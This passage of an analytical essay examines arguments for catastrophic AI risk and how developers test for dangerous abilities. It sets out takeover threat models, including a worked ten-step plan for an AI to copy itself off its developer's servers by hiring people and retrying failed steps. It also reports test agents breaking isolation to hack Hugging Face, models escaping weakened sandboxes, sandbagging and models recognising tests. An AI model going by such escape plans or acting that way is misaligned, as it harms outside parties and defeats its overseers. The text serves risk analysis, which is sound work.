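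The same example shows how fragile that protection is. If a human accomplice takes over the weak step and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the chance of success rises from 13 to 57 per cent. The accomplice could be a terrorist group, a hostile government or an employee who does not know what the plan is for. A developer could also close the gap by accident. OpenAI tripled a score by changing two settings, so a reassuring weakness in a test may only reflect a poor harness.

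Jaggedness is less directly relevant to the orthogonality thesis, which concerns goals. But Morris and colleagues describe a danger that requires no bad goal, which they call the "Golem Problem" after the clay servant of Jewish legend. A system might be superhuman at coding or science but lack the common sense to foresee the effects of its actions. For example, if it were told to free up space on a hospital's computers, it could find an ingenious way into a protected archive and delete the patient records.

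Good conduct can be uneven as well. Mitchell asks why models trained extensively to refuse dangerous requests still comply when someone words the request cleverly. Developers test behaviour much as they test ability, on a sample of situations, and then rely on the result elsewhere. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models the same problem for companies that choose AI systems by benchmark scores. Suppose a system handles three kinds of task correctly 99, 95 and 70 per cent of the time. Its average over equal numbers of each is 88 per cent, but a company whose work is four fifths the third kind, with the rest split evenly, will see only about 75 per cent. If a system's propensities are as uneven as its skills, it could behave well in nearly every test and still behave badly in the situations where its owners use it most.

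## Restating the risk argument as a set of dangerous abilities

A system can be superhuman at one task and poor at the next, so the risk argument is easier to assess if it names the abilities that would do the damage. Chalmers did something similar for the intelligence explosion when he replaced "intelligence" with the capacities G and H. The same approach to the whole argument gives four premises:

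1. Some set of abilities would be enough to cause a catastrophe against the defences people have now.
2. Developers are likely to build systems that have such a set, either in one system or spread over several.
3. Some of those systems will tend to use the abilities harmfully, or people will use them to do harm.
4. The defences people have by then will fail.

Nobody has to rank minds or say when AI reaches the human level to discuss these premises. But each one now needs its own evidence:

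| Premise | What the standard argument relied on | What it needs now |
|---|---|---|
| Enough abilities | A superintelligence would find a way | A route to the harm, with its steps and the inputs each step takes |
| Likely to exist | The intelligence explosion | Trends in each ability, and reasons for developers to want the whole set |
| Harmful use | The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence | Records of what systems do when harm would serve their goals, and of what people try to do with them |
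| Failed defences | Decisive strategic advantage | Figures on how fast people detect, repair and shut things down |

The fourth premise matters more than it did in the standard argument, where a superintelligence was bound to beat any defence. Suppose an AI can find flaws in hospital software faster than any human attacker. If the hospitals' own AI finds and repairs those flaws first, the patients would be safe even if the first three premises were true.

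### Abilities that bring power

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith came close to this form of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and says that "very little will rest on the term". He accepts that the cluster has many dimensions, but says that the quality of a house does too, and a mansion can still be preferable to a shack.

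His argument is about systems with three properties, which he calls APS systems:

- *Advanced capability.* The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or military and business strategy.
- *Agentic planning.* It makes and carries out plans to reach objectives, using a model of the world.
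- *Strategic awareness.* Its model of the world is good enough to work out what would happen if it gained more computing power, or tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could.

AlphaGo has the second property but not the third, because its model of the world covers only the Go board. A chatbot that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't have the second property unless it produces the plan to reach a goal of its own.

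Carlsmith's argument has six steps: (1) by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look good enough to use; (4) some of those in use will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. He put the chance of the first step at about 65 per cent and the chance of all six at about 5 per cent, which implies about a one in thirteen chance of the last five if the first is true. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10 per cent.

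He says that the first property doesn't require human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence, and he doesn't rely on rapid self-improvement or on one actor dominating the world. This leaves his threshold vague. He deliberately includes systems that might not be very threatening, and doubts that any threshold of capability is both necessary and sufficient for danger. Building an APS system would therefore not establish the first of the four premises above. His argument covers most of that premise in its fifth step, which requires the power-seeking to succeed despite everyone who tries to stop it.

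Carlsmith expects developers to combine the three properties mainly because the combination is useful. Running a company or a research programme, for example, involves planning in a world full of other people. He is cautious about this argument because people have often wrongly claimed that a machine would need some human ability to do a task. He would be substantially reassured if systems without the three properties turned out to do the same work.

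*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much of the same argument and includes another ability as a precondition. The system must know that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. This ability does no damage by itself, but it matters to the third premise because a system that can tell a test from real use can behave differently in each.

### Fewer abilities, or more workers

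An AI with only the abilities needed for a takeover wouldn't count as a superintelligence, but it would be just as dangerous. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, calls these abilities "crucial capabilities". He focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and expects there are others. He argues that the many dimensions of intelligence are no reason to dismiss worries about superintelligence, as some people do, because an AI would need to excel only in the dimensions that matter for doing harm.

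This is a good reply, but it doesn't tell us which dimensions those are or how much of each is enough. Sotala admits that the answer depends on circumstances. For example, a certain level of skill at designing pathogens might be catastrophic in a world without fast vaccine production but manageable in a world with it. A person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they controlled a nuclear arsenal, so a system in the right position might need very little ability.

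He also considers a less extreme outcome than world domination, in which an AI gains a "major strategic advantage". This is an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, and he defines a catastrophic risk as one of serious global damage and at least ten million deaths. An AI that wrecked civilization and itself in the same attack would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one.

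Such an AI might also act before it was ready. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of taking over if it acts today and a 40 per cent chance if it prepares for a year, but a rival AI has a 90 per cent chance of acting first and ruining its plans. Waiting gives it only a 4 per cent chance, so it does better by acting now. The attempt would probably fail, but it could still kill many people. Sotala calls one scenario of this kind "the wars of the desperate AIs".

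Sotala calls the scenarios "disjunctive" in his chapter title because any one of them would be enough for catastrophe. If there were five independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23 per cent. But if all five depended on people failing to shut down the same data centres, they would mostly happen together or not at all, and the chance of at least one could be close to 5 per cent. A long list of scenarios is therefore weaker evidence than it looks until someone checks what they have in common.

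The argument can also assume a very large number of AIs with ordinary abilities, rather than one AI with fewer abilities. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky assumes an AI that can do roughly any job a person could do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the United States armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent computers for still more copies.

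Karnofsky thinks the AI copies would look for a place where nobody could switch off the computers they run on. They might persuade or bribe people to rent servers for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing the company's work while using them for something else. They could then design weapons there. He admits that the details are speculative.

This version needs no superhuman ability, but it does need a wide range of abilities. Each copy has the full range of office skills, and together they need to be good at recruiting people, making money and keeping secrets. Having more copies doesn't make up for an ability they all lack. For example, if none of them could tell when a human accomplice was lying, a hundred million of them would still be easy to trap, at least until they found a way to improve.

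It also assumes that the copies would work together against people, which Karnofsky stipulates ("for some weird reason") so that he can ask who would win. When someone objects that many companies and governments would have their own AI, he answers that only the total numbers on each side matter. That holds if AI systems from competing companies side with each other against the people they work for. Otherwise the objection is strong, because some of the hundreds of millions of copies would be defending people.

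### When no single system has the whole set

The abilities could also be spread over many systems. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks this is the more natural way for AI to develop. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a world of specialised AI services, including one that creates new services. Together they could do anything, but no single one would be a general agent with plans for the world. People already organise work this way. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering, but gains little from having one person do all three.

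Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis against the idea that powerful AI will seek resources and survival. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, it can be combined with the goal of translating one document by noon using one computer. Bostrom's agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could go on checking them forever, but a service with limits on its time and resources as well as its results could not. The argument shows that safe systems of great ability are possible. It does not show that developers will build them with those limits, and Drexler expects that some people will want agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

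He also warns that criminals could use the services, that someone could use them to build a dangerous agent, and that services working together could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Carlsmith illustrates the last danger with a company that wants to automate its chief executive. One system generates plans, another predicts how much each plan will earn, a third predicts whether a panel of people would call it legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks for other systems. None of them is trying to make the company rich, but together they plan and act to do so.

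So the second premise has to cover combinations of systems. A company with 20 services has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, and testing each service separately would miss any ability that appears only in a group. Combinations can also include people. A system with excellent technical skills and no strategic awareness is no threat on its own, but a person who wants power can supply the strategy and direct it at each step.

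Drexler is more optimistic about the fourth premise, because an AI has none of Bostrom's superpowers if the defenders' AI is as good. He proposes that people use advanced services to simulate attacks, design defences with a wide margin of safety, and install them before any hostile superintelligent agent exists. The proposal depends on the defences coming first, and it includes continuous surveillance of anyone who might be building something dangerous, which many people would resist.

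Some parts of Drexler's picture have held up better than others. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique written more than four years later by someone who still accepts much of that picture, faults the report for leaving out foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report had given the critic the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each job, though Drexler may not have meant that. In his own update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler applies the services model to large language models and still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. A company can use one foundation model to provide fifty narrow services. But the model behind the translation service may also contain a great deal of knowledge about chemistry and computer security, so the service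 is narrow only because of how the company uses the model, which has much broader abilities.

### Losing control without an attack

All the versions so far involve somebody or something doing recognisable harm. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control permanently with no attack, no sudden jump in ability and no coordinated attempt by AI to gain power. In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed people to work in them. A government has much less reason to keep its citizens healthy and reasonably content if its taxes come from AI companies rather than from those citizens' wages.

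In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them to workers. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, while labour's share falls to 10 per cent. Workers now receive 100 units, so they are richer, but their smaller share of income gives companies less reason to make what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI companies bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. If the economy had only tripled, with the same fall in labour's share, workers would have received 30 units, half of what they started with.

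This version changes the third and fourth premises. The harm comes from ordinary use, as each company replaces staff because its competitors do. People's defences are voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and these get weaker as the harm grows. People could use the state to protect their economic position, but the companies that gain from automation would have more and more money to spend on influencing it.

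This version of the argument requires a wider range of abilities than any other, though it doesn't require brilliant strategy. Machines have to be better or cheaper than people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contains the objection that scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The objection matters here because a lasting weakness in AI would leave people with some bargaining power. If factories and power stations still needed human repair crews, those crews could strike, as dockers and miners have done very effectively. However, a small group of indispensable workers might not protect everyone else.

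### A plan with ten steps

Except for gradual disempowerment, these versions involve somebody carrying out a plan. Suppose an AI wants to copy itself to computers that its developer doesn't control. It has to find a security hole, get its files out unnoticed, obtain money, open an account with a company that rents out servers, and so on for ten steps, all of which have to work. If the steps are independent, we multiply their chances:

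| Chance of each step | Chance of the whole plan |
|---|---|
| Ten steps at 99% | 90% |
| Ten steps at 90% | 35% |
| Nine steps at 90% and one at 10% | 4% |

Over ten steps, raising the success rate of each step from 90 to 99 per cent turns a plan that usually fails into one that usually works. In the last row, suppose the weak step is opening the account, because the company asks for an identity document and a video call with the customer.

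The 4 per cent describes an AI that works alone and tries everything once. Several things could raise it:

| How the AI deals with the weak step | Chance of the whole plan |
|---|---|
| It makes ten separate attempts | 25% |
| It tries until it succeeds, but each failure has a one in five chance of exposing the plan | 14% |
| It pays a person, or uses another program, that succeeds 90% of the time | 35% |
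| It does that, and can also try every step twice | 90% |

The last row shows how much retries matter. A step that works 90 per cent of the time fails twice in a row only 1 per cent of the time, so a second attempt raises the success rate to 99 per cent. Software allows many retries, since a program can secretly try a thousand passwords on its own copy of a file. A bank that has just refused a suspicious customer is less likely to allow another attempt.

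Retries help only if failure is partly due to luck. If the AI fails the video call because it can't produce a convincing face, it will fail the hundredth call for the same reason. A helper or a new tool would still work. Evidence about a weak step therefore has to show why the AI fails and whether anyone sells what it lacks.

Like retrying, running many copies of a system raises the chance that a plan succeeds at least once. If a hundred systems each tried the 4 per cent plan independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 98 per cent. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because copies of one model would tend to fail in the same way, and the server companies would probably change their checks after the first few attempts. Even so, a low success rate in a single trial is not very reassuring about a system that runs in millions of copies.

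The same arithmetic is encouraging for defenders, who need to make only one step very hard to complete, retry or buy. The video call is a poor step to target, since an AI can hire someone to make it. Obtaining a rare material that only a few laboratories sell might be a better one.

### Whether general intelligence comes back in

The versions need different amounts of breadth, and they put it in different places:

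| Version | Abilities it needs | Where they have to be |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Top performance at tasks that bring power, planning, and an understanding of power | One system, or several working as one |
| Karnofsky | Whatever a remote worker can do, and coordination | Every copy |
| Sotala | One or more crucial capabilities | One AI or many, with freedom to act |
| Drexler | Specialised skills of every kind | A pool of services, directed by people or by other software |
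| Kulveit and colleagues | Better or cheaper work in nearly every role | The whole economy |

A critic could say that a list of dangerous abilities is only general intelligence under another name. Someone who starts the list with hacking soon has to add persuasion, because the AI needs accomplices, and business sense, because it has to pay them. Then they have to add secrecy, planning and judgement of character. The finished list describes a generally intelligent agent, so every objection to that idea applies again.

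The critic has a point in three places. The first is the plan itself, since a real plan has many kinds of steps, and someone or something has to be competent at each.

Opposition adds to this. Opponents can block the routes that avoid an AI's weaknesses, so its worst ability matters more than its average. Suppose an AI that nobody is watching has a route of five steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, which gives it a 59 per cent chance overall. If defenders notice and block that route, it may have to take another that replaces one of those steps with one it has only a 10 per cent chance of completing, and its overall chance falls to about 7 per cent. The AI also has to cope with moves that nobody planned for, and no one can list in advance the abilities this will take. Carlsmith thinks planning is so useful because it works in new and complex environments that allow little trial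 and error, which fairly describes a struggle with people who are trying to stop the AI.

Training may also produce these abilities together, even if nobody wants them all. Carlsmith points to GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict text and later fine-tuned for specific tasks such as coding. He suggests that for jobs with little training data, such as running a company or designing a railway, the cheapest method may be to build a system that can learn almost any task. He also gives commercial reasons for generality, noting that people carry a phone instead of a separate torch, camera and microphone, although the best torches and cameras are better than the ones in a phone.

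A defender can accept all this and still reject the conclusion, because the generality that comes back is weaker than the kind in the standard argument. It requires only the abilities needed for the steps of a particular plan, and several systems and a few paid helpers can supply these between them. Nobody needs to combine the abilities into a score or show that a system is smarter than people overall, and the system can be hopeless at everything the plan doesn't use. Plans also vary greatly in the range of abilities they need. Breaking into badly protected computers and spreading from one to the next takes few kinds of skill, while holding territory against an alert army takes nearly every skill that a state has.

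The restated argument also makes the link between abilities something to measure. In the standard argument, a machine that is superb at AI research is superintelligent, and therefore superb at strategy too. Anyone making the restated argument has to show that training a machine in AI research also improves its strategy. The mixed evidence on how far skills transfer between tasks suggests that this will be true for only some pairs of abilities.

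The critic is right about the most extreme outcome. To defeat all of humanity without human help and against determined opposition, an AI would need abilities nearly as broad as those of a whole human society, and restating the argument in terms of abilities doesn't make that breadth any easier to achieve. The restated argument is strongest for catastrophes that need fewer steps, give defenders less time to respond, or involve people on the attacking side.

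Restating the argument as a set of abilities can also fail in the same way as the stories about magic. If a defender adds an ability to the set whenever a critic finds a gap in the plan, "the dangerous set" comes to mean "whatever it would take", which explains no more than "superintelligent" did. To avoid this, the defender has to list the abilities in advance, with a level for each, and accept that a system below those levels isn't dangerous by that route. People who say a system is safe because it lacks some ability need a list too, and it should include what the system could get by hiring someone.

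## Testing AI systems for specific dangerous abilities

AI developers and governments already list dangerous abilities and test for them one at a time. An influential early list appears in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. It covers nine abilities an AI system could have: hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building AI systems, awareness of its own situation, and spreading copies of itself. Most of Bostrom's six superpowers appear in some form, though earning money does not.

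Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to do two kinds of testing. Dangerous capability evaluations measure what harm a model could do, and alignment evaluations measure its propensity to do it.

### What the developers track

Many developers now publish capability thresholds, which are levels of a specific ability that call for extra safeguards. METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counted twelve developers with such policies. Three of the best known are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026):

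| Ability | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.3 (May 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High: helps people with basic training make a known weapon. Critical: helps experts make a dangerous new one | CB-1 and CB-2, which are similar to OpenAI's two levels | Tracked, with radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Hacking | High: removes obstacles to large-scale attacks. Critical: breaks into many well-protected systems without human help | Tested, but separately from the policy's main risks | Tracked |
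| AI research | High: as useful as giving every researcher a good engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research | AI makes two years' progress in one | Tracked, together with misalignment |
| Manipulating people | Outside the framework | Not among the policy's main risks | Tracked |

None of these thresholds mentions general intelligence or the human level, so a model can reach one while remaining hopeless at something else.

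The developers disagree most about persuasion, an ability in which some AI models have outdone elite debaters. Google DeepMind tracks it as a possible severe danger, but OpenAI moved it out of its framework in 2025 and now handles it through rules on how people may use its products.

OpenAI also studies a second list of abilities, for which it has not set thresholds. These include a model's ability to copy itself without help, undermine safeguards, and "sandbag", which means doing badly on purpose. They are much closer than weapons to the dangers described in the standard argument. Carlsmith's argument, for example, is largely about systems that would do such things.

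The frameworks change often. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's policy went through four versions between February and May 2026, and Anthropic (2026) says the last one revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to track the danger better. Developers have to correct badly written thresholds, but they can also move a threshold because their next model is about to reach it. Outsiders can tell the difference only if they know which test results would have crossed the old threshold.

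### Where systems stand

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking functions.

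Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model at CB-1 in chemistry and biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 could not do this.

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, also stayed below CB-2. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, one test gave 32 participants 16 hours to work on a research problem with the model, half on viruses that infect bacteria and half on rare earths, a group of metals. Of these, 27 said they could not have finished in time without it. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude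 Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have put it above. This is a serious weakness because, if each model is only a little better than the last, a developer with no fixed cutoff score can always decide that the latest improvement isn't the one that matters.

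The threshold for AI research is harder still to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic said that confidently ruling out that a model had met its threshold at the time was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, concludes that the model has not met the current threshold, though Anthropic calls this assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day Anthropic told the US financial regulator that the company had met the threshold, judging by the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress.

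Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. Mowshowitz finds the system card's judgement hard to accept after METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times.

Part of the difficulty is that this threshold measures returns to intelligence rather than an ability. The argument about self-improvement depends on those returns. But the pace of research depends on a company's chips, staff and data as well as its models, so the same model could double the pace at one company and barely change it at another. Testing a model alone therefore can't show whether a company has reached the threshold.

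### A simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI can carry out a whole cyber attack. It built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to gain full control, and estimated that this would take a human expert about 14 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

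With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent. In April 2026 the institute reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22.

Completing the whole chain is better evidence of danger than a high score on separate hacking exercises, because a model that consistently failed at any one step would never finish. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need a 96 per cent chance of success at each one to finish three times in ten.

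The simulation was easier than many real attacks because nobody was defending the network and the model lost nothing by setting off an alarm. The result is therefore strong evidence about the attacker's abilities but much weaker evidence for the fourth premise of the restated argument, that people's defences will fail.

### A real laboratory

Testing abilities in biology requires a different kind of experiment, because a model that answers questions well may still be little help to someone working in a lab. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempted five tasks that together resemble the laboratory work of producing a virus.

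| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row represents four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

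The models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help. Only nine people finished the workflow, so even a doubling of the success rate could easily have gone undetected.

The trial ran from June to August 2025 with the models of that time, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1, a much later model, is at CB-1. It does show why developers shouldn't infer from a written test that a model gives practical help. The missing input was manual skill, the kind of thing critics have in mind when they object that intelligence can't do everything.

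### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but had found a way to communicate. METR thought the agents' main purpose was to understand how the test was scored.

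OpenAI says that Astra, the first model it rated Critical, was not involved, so a system below that level carried out the break-in.

The incident is good evidence for part of the restated argument. AI systems seriously harmed an outside company, Hugging Face, although they were far from superior to people at everything. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was still failing at the ARC-AGI-3 games. The incident also gives some support to instrumental convergence, because the agents' limited aim of learning about a test led them to computers they had no permission to use.

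The incident is weak evidence for the rest of the standard argument. The agents gained no lasting power, and people found out and stepped in. OpenAI had also put them in a hacking test, where their job was to break into things. Their apparent purpose of scoring well doesn't require a strange final goal either, since a system that developers reward for high scores has an obvious reason to pursue them. One incident can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

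### What a list of abilities leaves out

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts an ability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and immediate or irreversible. These are reasonable criteria for deciding where to spend effort, but an ability can be dangerous before anyone knows how to measure it. The criteria also suit gradual disempowerment less well than some other kinds of catastrophe, because the dangerous ability there is doing ordinary jobs well and cheaply, which might cause no immediate harm. No framework in the table has a threshold for that ability.

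Separate thresholds can also miss combinations. A model that writes convincing messages and is fairly good at finding software flaws might fall short of every threshold, yet be very useful to a criminal who needs both abilities. Testers can set tasks that mix abilities, as the UK institute did with its 32 steps, or test people and AI together, as Hong and colleagues did, but they still have to think of the right mixture. At Hugging Face, the important combination was hundreds of copies of the same kind of system, which no test of a single agent would have shown.

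Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model solves a problem once in every ten attempts. A tester who runs it once will probably conclude that it can't solve the problem, while one who runs it ten times has a 65 per cent chance of seeing it succeed. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as keeping the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. It thought the resulting underestimate was probably small. But in the UK institute's experiment, Opus 4.6 got much further through the same network when it could use more tokens, so such underestimates can be large.

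A model's success on a test proves more than its failure. A model that breaks into a test network has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have used too few tokens or given it poor tools, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. It is therefore harder for a developer to show that a model is below a threshold than to show that it is above one.

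*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the document sets thresholds but contains almost nothing about the tests themselves. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by frontierrisk, approves of most of the recent changes but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. Both criticisms matter more because test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try, and a company under pressure to release a model has a reason not to try too hard.

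### Able to, but inclined not to

Even a perfect test of ability would leave out propensity. Anthropic put recent models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep a program away from everything else. Most of the tasks had no solution inside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used passwords or files from outside:

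| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 is the best of these models at cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic, and it overstepped least often. Someone who judged the models by hacking ability alone would have ranked it the most dangerous.

These figures can't simply replace the ability tests. Among recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards, most often voiced suspicion that they were being tested. According to Anthropic, their conduct in real use is harder to predict as a result. As with GPT-6.2 Astra, a good score may only mean that the model has recognised the test. A model that recognises an ability test could also hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists both possibilities among its limitations,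 along with the chance that abilities and propensities will change suddenly as models grow.

### A general measure as an alarm

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed returning to something like a single scale. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company argues for limits on "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and for thresholds based on perplexity and other tests. OpenAI calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ".

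Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, then over $N$ words:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the right word a 25 per cent chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four words each time. If it gives the right word a 50 per cent chance, its perplexity is 2. Lower is better. (Models actually predict tokens, which are often parts of words.)

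Such a measure is attractive because nobody has to list the dangers in advance. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a large fall in perplexity is a reason to expect gains in abilities that nobody has tested. Developers can also measure perplexity during training, before they have built the tools and scenarios that a serious hacking test requires.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with its own code, so outsiders can't check them. Perplexity also wouldn't reflect improvements in the software around a model. For example, the change of harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score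 on the ARC-AGI-3 games presumably didn't affect how well the model predicts text.

Anthropic's first scaling policy shows how hard it is to predict a specific danger from a general quantity like computing power. It required tests with enough margin that a model with six times the effective computing power still wouldn't cross a threshold. In 2024 Anthropic conceded that its techniques couldn't make such predictions confidently and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

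Perplexity is also an odd basis for a limit defined relative to human ability. It can rank models on the same text, but people don't have a natural place on the scale. Researchers could calculate a human score by asking volunteers to guess the next word, but a model that guesses better than they do might still be worse at running a company or fighting a war. Comparing a model with people across the whole range of human abilities would again require deciding how much weight to give each ability.

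A general score is more useful as a warning than as a limit. A sharp improvement can be a reason for a developer to repeat its ability tests before going further, but a flat score is no reason to skip them. OpenAI's proposal partly allows for this because a company could not pass the first threshold on a score alone. The company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing, which OpenAI says has become harder as its models have become more capable.
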